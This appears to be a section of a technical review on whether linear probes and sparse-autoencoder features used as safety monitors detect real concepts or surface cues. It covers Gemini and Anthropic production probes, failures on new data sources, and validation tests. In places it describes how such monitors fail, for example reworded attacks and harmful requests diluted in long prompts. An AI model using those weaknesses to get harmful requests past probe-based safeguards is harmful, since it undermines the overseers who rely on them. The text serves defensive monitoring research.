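Probing a later token worked better. David and colleagues added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, trained a probe on the end of that text, and then removed the text so the model could answer as usual. Detection was 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on messages with errors near the end. The errors' effect on the hidden state has mostly faded by the time the probe reads it.

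All these probe results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear how much a larger model would lose. There are also no separate results for languages other than English, where losses may well be larger. Ghosh and Jyothi found that unusual tokenization hurts the same Llama model more in other languages.

### How production probes pool over positions

Google and Anthropic both use probes that combine many positions, though neither chose this design because of typing errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to read Gemini 2.5 Flash and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The main difficulty was prompt length. The team trained most of the probes on short prompts, but some test prompts contained a harmful request among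 an average of more than 900,000 tokens of code.

The simplest design scores each token j with the same weights w and takes the average over all n tokens:

f = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and 100 harmless tokens score −1 each. The average is +2, and the probe raises an alarm. With 900,000 harmless tokens instead, the average is about −1, and the probe misses the request.

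Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents this dilution but gives long prompts more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the probe will flag 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. For the window that ends at token t, the average is

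v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, with j running from t − 9 to t

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is a learned attention weight. One odd token has less influence than under a plain maximum, and the rest of the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage.

In the table, "MultiMax" is a probe that adds up the highest scores from several scoring rules. The last row shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the text.

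| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

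The last column is the closest to a test of wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack in a different form, and a language model checked that the responses were still harmful. The ten-token probe missed five times as many of these requests as of the originals, so better pooling solves the problem of length but not of wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed more than twice as many, which suggests that some of the new versions are harder for any classifier to recognise or are mislabelled. Still, the probe's performance fell far more than Flash's.

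Training on long prompts is another solution. An attention-weighted probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training it required 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and Gemini's otherwise. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower overall error rate than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty is large.

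*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage system, which covers requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. First, a linear probe scores the conversation as the model writes. The probe's training averages its scores over a sliding window of tokens so that one unusual token doesn't count as harmful content. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

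Windows and attention weights should make these systems fairly robust to a few typos, judging by the Llama results. This is an extrapolation, because the published figures don't isolate the effect of typos.

### When the whole source is new

Typing errors are a mild change compared with text from an unfamiliar source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained linear probes to detect malicious ones. The usual test holds out random prompts from the same datasets. Fomin also trained probes on 17 of the datasets and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset.

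| Model | AUROC, familiar sources | AUROC, new sources |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A probe can do well on familiar sources without recognising malice. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. A linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 89% accuracy from Llama's hidden states and 97% from SAE features. But source recognition can't be the whole problem, because accuracy also fell on datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, in one case from 94.5% to 69.1%.

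The AUROCs for new sources may exaggerate the loss somewhat. Each combines the scores of many probes, one per held-out dataset. If the probes' scores are on different scales, the combined ranking can be poor even if each probe ranks its own dataset well. When David and colleagues repeated the test with 29 datasets, one type of probe averaged 0.84 within datasets but only 0.75 on the combined scores.

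Measuring detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, with a separate threshold for each dataset, avoids this problem and gives worse results. David and colleagues' last-token probe detected an average of 38.9% of malicious messages across the seven held-out datasets that contain both classes, compared with 97.4% in the ordinary test. The two averages cover different mixtures of data, but the drop is nearly five times the loss from typing errors. Detection on individual datasets ranged from 0.5% to 93.5%. Applying the probe after the added text raised the average only to 47.2%.

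The probes did just as badly on some harmless datasets. With a fixed threshold, all five types of probe flagged over 97% of the conversations in one such dataset, which was about using software tools.

This cannot all be attributed to wording, because a held-out dataset may contain new kinds of attack as well as a new layout. Fomin tried to separate the two by removing from Llama's hidden states the 16 directions that best identified the source dataset. If these directions contained only irrelevant information about the source, removing them should have improved accuracy on new datasets. Instead, average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 when random directions were removed. It rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. The directions that identify a prompt's source apparently also help to show whether it is malicious.

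Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including this one, and the best gained 0.7 points. Even so, the probes compare reasonably well with Meta's LlamaGuard, a safety classifier that reads only the text. At similar false-alarm rates, a Llama probe tested on new sources caught 60% of jailbreaks, compared with 29% for LlamaGuard. For plainly harmful requests, the probe caught 65% and LlamaGuard caught 97%.

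### Features that detect the dataset

An SAE feature with a readable name might seem a safer basis for a monitor than a probe whose weights nobody can interpret. Fomin tested this by training a classifier on SAE features and checking how much its weights depended on particular datasets. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j with all datasets included and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

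rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

A retention near 1 means no single dataset matters much. A retention near 0 means the feature loses nearly all its weight when one particular dataset is missing, and a negative retention means the weight changes sign. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% in Llama-3.1-8B and 44% in Gemma-3-27B had a retention below 0.5. That cutoff is arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the share from 14% to 56%.

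Removing the 14 unstable features in Llama lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated for them, so a developer can't repair such a classifier just by deleting the features that look suspicious.

### Inserting a few tokens

Reasoning is a harder test for SAE features than malicious prompts, because it depends on how statements relate to each other. Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing each feature's activity in worked solutions with its activity in ordinary text. But words such as "wait" and "therefore" are more common in worked solutions, so a feature that responds only to those words would be mistaken for a reasoning feature.

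Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this by moving the words. Their main experiments used two Gemma 3 models and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference between the two kinds of text, and then did the following for each feature:

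1. Find the tokens on which the feature is most active in reasoning text.
2. Insert a few of these, usually three, into 64-token passages of ordinary web text.
3. Divide the rise in the feature's average activation by its standard deviation.

Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which Ma and colleagues count as weak dependence on tokens. Between 23% and 66% rose by at least 0.8, a large effect. These figures use each feature's strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens, which probably inflates them a little.

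For 30% to 78% of the features, 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the feature's total activation. The insertion effect was much weaker in two Gemma 2 models, averaging 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, so how much features depend on particular tokens varies with the model or its SAE.

Dependence on tokens doesn't always count against a feature. A good feature for vehicles would probably be most active on a few dozen words such as "boat" and "truck", and inserting "boat" into a recipe should activate it. Activation by inserted words counts more against a reasoning feature, because adding three words to a web page doesn't turn it into an argument.

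Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAE features might capture such cues rather than the reasoning itself. In their simplified model, reasoning text always has a component along one cue direction, while the reasoning itself varies over many other directions. The SAE's penalty on activity reduces every activation by a fixed amount, or to zero if it was smaller than that. For example, suppose the cue has length 1 and the rest also has a length of about 1, but spread evenly over 100 directions, so that each typically holds about 0.1. If the penalty removes 0.3, the cue still has length 0.7, but only about 0.04% of the squared length of the rest remains. Unlike feature absorption, this effect doesn't require one feature to be a special case of another.

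Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro 248 of the features that the insertion test left unexplained. The model guessed what each feature detected, then tried to write text that activated the feature without containing reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

This standard is very strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and most useful detectors would fail such a search. The result shows that no single feature tracked reasoning reliably, but it gives no error rate for ordinary text. Ma and colleagues point out that the information could be spread over many features, and a probe that combines them might still detect it.

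### Making SAEs less dependent on tokens

Much of the problem may come from how SAEs learn. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a public SAE for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. A hidden state usually resembles what the model would compute from the last few tokens alone, and some short sequences are millions of times more frequent than others. An SAE can therefore greatly reduce its reconstruction error by memorising the frequent sequences.

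Their remedy is to give the SAE this information for free. They add a table with one learned vector T(t) for each token t, so that the reconstruction becomes

â = W f + b + T(t)

where f contains the feature activations, W the feature directions, and b a constant vector. The features then only have to account for what the token alone doesn't explain. In the new SAEs, fewer than 5% of features responded strongly to any single token on its own. The table also improved reconstruction in Pythia-1.4B.

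Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 features from each SAE without knowing which one they came from, on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. With the table, the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another. The samples are small, and the public SAE scored 2.5 without a table. Feature activations also come from the full hidden state, so a feature can still respond to a token.

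In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a Mean-Chunk SAE, which encodes the average hidden state over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens instead of each token's hidden state. Averaging reduces the influence of any one token's details. They trained it on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and compared it with a token-level SAE of the same size.

To measure how many features represent more than wording, one study sampled 1,000 from each SAE and showed a language model ten texts that strongly activated each feature. A feature passed if a single concept explained at least six of the texts and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, could explain them. In the Mean-Chunk SAE, 34.8% of features passed, compared with 17.2% in the token-level SAE. About two-thirds of the Mean-Chunk features still failed, either because a surface rule explained their texts or because the texts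 had no clear common pattern.

A second test concerned backtracking, where a text revises an earlier plan. "Wait" often signals this, but it can also mean "stay where you are". Wang and colleagues chose one feature from each SAE to detect backtracking and had a language model write new passages that contained backtracking but not the usual cue words. The Mean-Chunk feature detected backtracking in 66% of these passages, and the token-level feature in under 5%.

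That contrast probably overstates the advantage, because the new passages also avoided words that had activated the token-level features, which made the test harder for those features in particular. Backtracking was one of five kinds of reasoning, and the 66% comes from a single feature on 100 passages that a language model wrote. Still, this test measures the effect of wording more directly than the pass rates do, because the passages keep the content and change the words.

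A monitor built on such features would dilute brief signals, as a probe does when it averages over a long prompt. The passages about backtracking were 280 to 420 words long, and the revision of the plan was spread over much of the text. A single harmful sentence in a 512-token chunk would contribute far less to the average. Detecting it might require shorter chunks, in which individual words affect the average more.

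## How can one tell a concept probe from a surface probe?

A probe that classifies 99% of held-out examples correctly may be detecting a concept, the words that usually accompany it, or the dataset each example came from. No single test separates these explanations, but several tests each rule out some of them. It makes sense to start with the tests that are easiest to run, because a causal experiment is unnecessary if a classifier that uses only word counts matches the probe's accuracy.

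### Random labels

Li and Subramani's test with random labels is called a control task. Hewitt and Liang proposed the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each English word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so "boat" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred. These tags don't depend on grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The table gives accuracy on the real and random tags, and the difference between them (selectivity), for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

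| Probe and input | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The larger neural network probe can learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking the probe barely lowers that accuracy but makes it much worse at learning arbitrary labels. Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer is hardly better than an untrained network. But a probe on the second layer is worse at memorising words than one on the untrained network, so it must get more of its accuracy from something other than word identity.

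A probe can have low selectivity without being flawed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It scored 74% on random tags, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe could have learned the random labels.

Whole messages rarely repeat, so a control task for them should assign random labels to something that does, such as the topic or the source. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with position. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and patching succeeds more often with states from early positions. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels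 within each position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the shuffled control by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in Qwen-2.5-7B, so they must use more than position.

A control task requires training one extra probe for each real one. If a probe passes, memorisation is an unlikely explanation for its accuracy, but a probe that detects medical vocabulary would also pass, because the vocabulary is in the hidden state.

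### Poorer inputs

A baseline replaces the model's hidden states with something less informative. Random vectors are the weakest choice because comparing a probe against them can't reveal a shortcut in the choice of words, as in Liao and Shi's rhyme test. An untrained copy of the model is better because its hidden states still depend on which words occur and where.

For most concepts, a classifier that receives only the text is even more useful, and it takes almost no compute. For probes that detect unsafe prompts, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried classifiers based on word counts, word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length, and the character sequences did best. In experiments on identifying a text's author, Laubrock added 14 surface statistics, such as punctuation, and a probe on the average of the input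 embeddings, which contains everything the model receives except the order of the tokens.

If the text classifier does as well as the probe, the test data can't show that the probe detects anything beyond surface form. It still might, since two classifiers can give the same answers using different information. Finding out requires examples on which a concept probe and the text classifier would give different answers.

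### Making the cue and the concept disagree

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it asks to change something, as a booking does. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes got all three right for 94% of 920 new requests, compared with 86% for the best text-only classifier.

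They then used GPT-5 to write 220 requests with misleading wording. For example, one request states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. This sounds like a request to check live inventory, but the answer is already in the text. The probes' scores fell to 60%, and those of the text-only classifiers fell to between 36% and 39%. The probes therefore pick up information that these classifiers miss, but they also depend considerably on wording.

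Each misleading request targets one of the three properties. On the targeted property, the probes were right 73% of the time for outside information, 67% for calculation and 97% for changes. Guessing would score 50%, and a probe that relied only on the misleading cue would score far lower. The labels follow the explicit verb, so "find a hotel" never counts as a booking. This makes changes partly a surface property, which may explain the 97%.

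Kim and Lee used words like "hour" and "university" for the same purpose when they tested the article direction. Another option is to remove the cue from the training data. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) does this with pairs of sentences that share a morally loaded verb but differ in moral status. A classifier based on single words scores 0.63 on these pairs, while the probes score 0.85 even on sentence constructions they weren't trained on.

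This test requires someone to write and label the examples. Two hundred are enough to measure an accuracy of 70% to within about six points either way.

### Comparing directions between contexts

Testing a probe on scripts, languages or question formats absent from its training data changes many surface cues at once, so if the probe still works, those cues are unlikely to explain its accuracy. Poor transfer is harder to interpret, because the direction that separates the classes may differ in the new context, or only the threshold may. Measuring the angle between directions fitted separately in each context helps to distinguish these two cases.

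Noise in the fitted directions lowers their cosine even if the true directions coincide. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction for one behaviour on two halves of its data and got a cosine of 0.82. Let c be the cosine between two contexts, and r₁ and r₂ the cosines between two halves within each. If the errors are independent and every direction comes from the same number of examples, then

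α ≈ c / √(r₁r₂)

With r₁ = r₂ = 0.82, a measured cosine of 0.60 becomes 0.73 after correction. The correction works best for differences between class averages, because a trained probe's weights also depend on its regularisation. It needs labelled examples in both contexts but no other data.

### Three diagnostics from vision models

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a mathematical reason to distrust accuracy alone. A wide enough network with random weights lets a linear probe recover almost any smooth function of the input. In their simulation, about 100 units were enough to recover two hidden variables almost perfectly. They propose three further diagnostics:

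- Reverse predictivity: how much of the variance in the hidden states can a linear map from the known factors explain? The ceiling for k independent factors is the share of variance in the k directions along which the states vary most.
- Spectral concentration: are those leading directions themselves linear functions of the factors?
- Transfer: does a probe trained under one condition work under another?

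One study tested six vision transformers on simple scenes drawn in two styles, varying the positions of people and animals. In DINOv3-B/16, a linear probe explained 88% of the variation in position, but position explained only 18% of the variance in the hidden states, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles in the trained model, and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained copy.

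All six models had higher reverse predictivity than their untrained copies. Results on other images were less consistent. On two standard benchmarks, training improved the probe's accuracy but lowered reverse predictivity. In larger DINOv3 models, position was easier to read out but accounted for a smaller share of the variance.

Kutluozen and colleagues write that the diagnostics apply unchanged to language models, but they haven't tested this. The transfer diagnostic should carry over well. The other two diagnostics measure how dominant a property is, so "is a vehicle" can score low on them even if its abstraction score is 1.

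The scores also depend on how common the property is. If a yes-or-no concept moves the hidden state by a distance D and a share p of the texts contain it, it contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance. This contribution is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01. We should therefore expect a low score for one rare concept among thousands, and such a score doesn't mean the probe detects surface form.

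### Removing the direction

Removal tests delete what the probe reads and then check whether a new probe can still find the property and whether the model behaves differently. The standard method, iterative null-space projection, comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*:

1. Train a linear probe.
2. Remove every hidden state's component along the probe's direction.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing.

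One round of null-space projection is often not enough to remove a property, because several directions can carry it. On a set of word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49%. A small neural network still reached 85%, so the vectors still contained information about gender. For this reason, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also tests erased representations with non-linear classifiers. A property that is undetectable across a whole dataset can also remain detectable within part of it. For example, projection might hide gender overall but not among nurses.

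Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) added the check on behaviour in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed grammatical properties from BERT's 768-dimensional final hidden states and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. BERT could see the word in this experiment, and it was right 94% of the time before the removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
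|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Word prediction at this layer seems to depend on part of speech but not on where a phrase starts, even though a probe can detect phrase starts well. We can conclude little from the last row, because removing 738 of 768 dimensions destroys nearly all the information.

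Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of three properties. They recommend mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between the class's average and the average of the other classes. For detailed parts of speech, this reduced word prediction accuracy to 65%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 94%. *LEACE* (2023), which needs more computation but provably removes all linear information about the property, gave similar results.

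Even so, the removed direction may not represent the concept alone. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use a correlated cue even if the concept alone would give perfect accuracy. Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept and the second the cue, with two hard examples at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and two easy ones at (3, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the concept classifies all four correctly, and the nearest example is at distance 1 from the boundary. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also classifies all four correctly, but the nearest is at distance 1.41. Training that maximises this distance therefore produces the mixed probe. Removing its direction erases part of the cue as well as part of the concept, so a change in behaviour could come from the loss of either.

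The two checks can come out in four ways:

| New probe | Model's behaviour | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Changes more than with random directions | The model uses the property or something removed with it |
| Fails | Stays the same | The model doesn't need the property in linear form at this layer |
| Succeeds | Changes more than with random directions | The model is sensitive to this direction, but the property is still available |
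| Succeeds | Stays the same | Inconclusive |

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports the third outcome in a bracket-matching task. Deleting the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by almost a third, but a new probe read the property as well as before. A researcher who skipped the second probe would have concluded that the model needed the property. Training a second probe takes very little compute. The random directions should also carry about as much variance as the deleted one, or the comparison is unfair.

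A lack of change after removing a direction is equally easy to misread. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) removed a preference direction from Gemma-3-27B, and 98% to 99% of the model's choices stayed the same, even though steering at one of the same layers had affected them. The paper's simplest explanation is that many other directions also carry the choice. Later layers can also restore what was removed at an earlier layer, which is why *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed its direction at all 80 layers.

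*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed SAE features and measured how often the model's true-or-false answers flipped. Removing features that matter to both the probe and the model flipped 13% to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that matter only to the probe and 1% for random features. A probe can therefore be accurate while relying partly on features that have little effect on the model's answers.

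### An invented example: requests for medical advice

In an invented example, a company trains a linear probe to detect when a user asks for medical advice. The training data are 2,000 questions from a health forum and 2,000 ordinary chat messages, and the probe classifies over 99% of held-out messages correctly. But the forum questions are full of words like "dose" and "symptoms", so the probe may be detecting medical vocabulary rather than requests for advice.

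The company gives each of 200 topics a random label. A probe trained on these labels gets 71% right on new messages about the same topics, so memorising topics can't explain the original probe's 99% accuracy on the real labels. But a word-count classifier gets 98% on the real labels. Neither test needs new data, and together they take an afternoon.

Next, two people spend several days writing 800 messages, 200 for each combination of request and vocabulary. The table shows an example message and the probe's average score for each combination. The probe classifies a message as a request for advice if its score is above zero.

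| | Medical words | No medical words |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for advice | "What dose of ibuprofen is safe with my blood pressure tablets?" (+3) | "Everything spins when I get out of bed. Should I wait it out?" (+0.5) |
| Doesn't ask | "Correct the spelling in my essay on insulin." (−0.5) | "Plan a weekend in Lisbon." (−3) |

The probe responds to both the concept and the cue, since asking for advice raises its score by 3.5 and medical words raise it by 2.5. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the probe detects 69% of requests for advice without medical words and wrongly flags 31% of medical messages that ask for no advice.

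The company can use the same messages to check whether the model has the same problem. It computes the direction from "doesn't ask" to "asks" separately for messages with and without medical words. The cosine between the two directions is 0.72, and the cosine between directions from two halves of the same group is 0.80. Dividing the first by the second gives a corrected value of 0.90. The model therefore represents the request in nearly the same way with either vocabulary, and the problem is in the probe's training data. The company retrains the probe on equal numbers of messages from all four groups, and the new probe gets about 95% right in each group on unfamiliar topics.

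Translating the messages into Spanish and rewriting them as long emails takes another week, including checks by native speakers. In Spanish, the new probe detects only 70% of requests, but its AUROC is 0.98, so a new threshold should fix most of the problem. On the emails, its AUROC is 0.80, which changing the threshold can't improve. The company should add emails to the training data and test on another format.

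Finally, the company removes the direction by mean projection, which takes a few hours of computing. A new linear probe then scores only 52%, but the model still recommends a doctor in 78% of its answers to requests for advice, compared with 80% before and 79% after removing random directions. The company therefore has no evidence that the model uses this direction to recommend a doctor, which would matter if it wanted to steer the model. For monitoring, the information only has to be readable, so it is more important to measure detection at a 1% false-alarm rate on a source that contributed no training data. Other probes have lost much of their accuracy on such sources.

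These tests can't rule out a cue that nobody thought to vary. In all of the company's requests, people ask about their own bodies, so the probe may detect personal worry. A nurse's question about a standard dose would test that, as would a worried message about rent. The results also may not hold for users who disguise their requests, because the company wrote no disguised messages.
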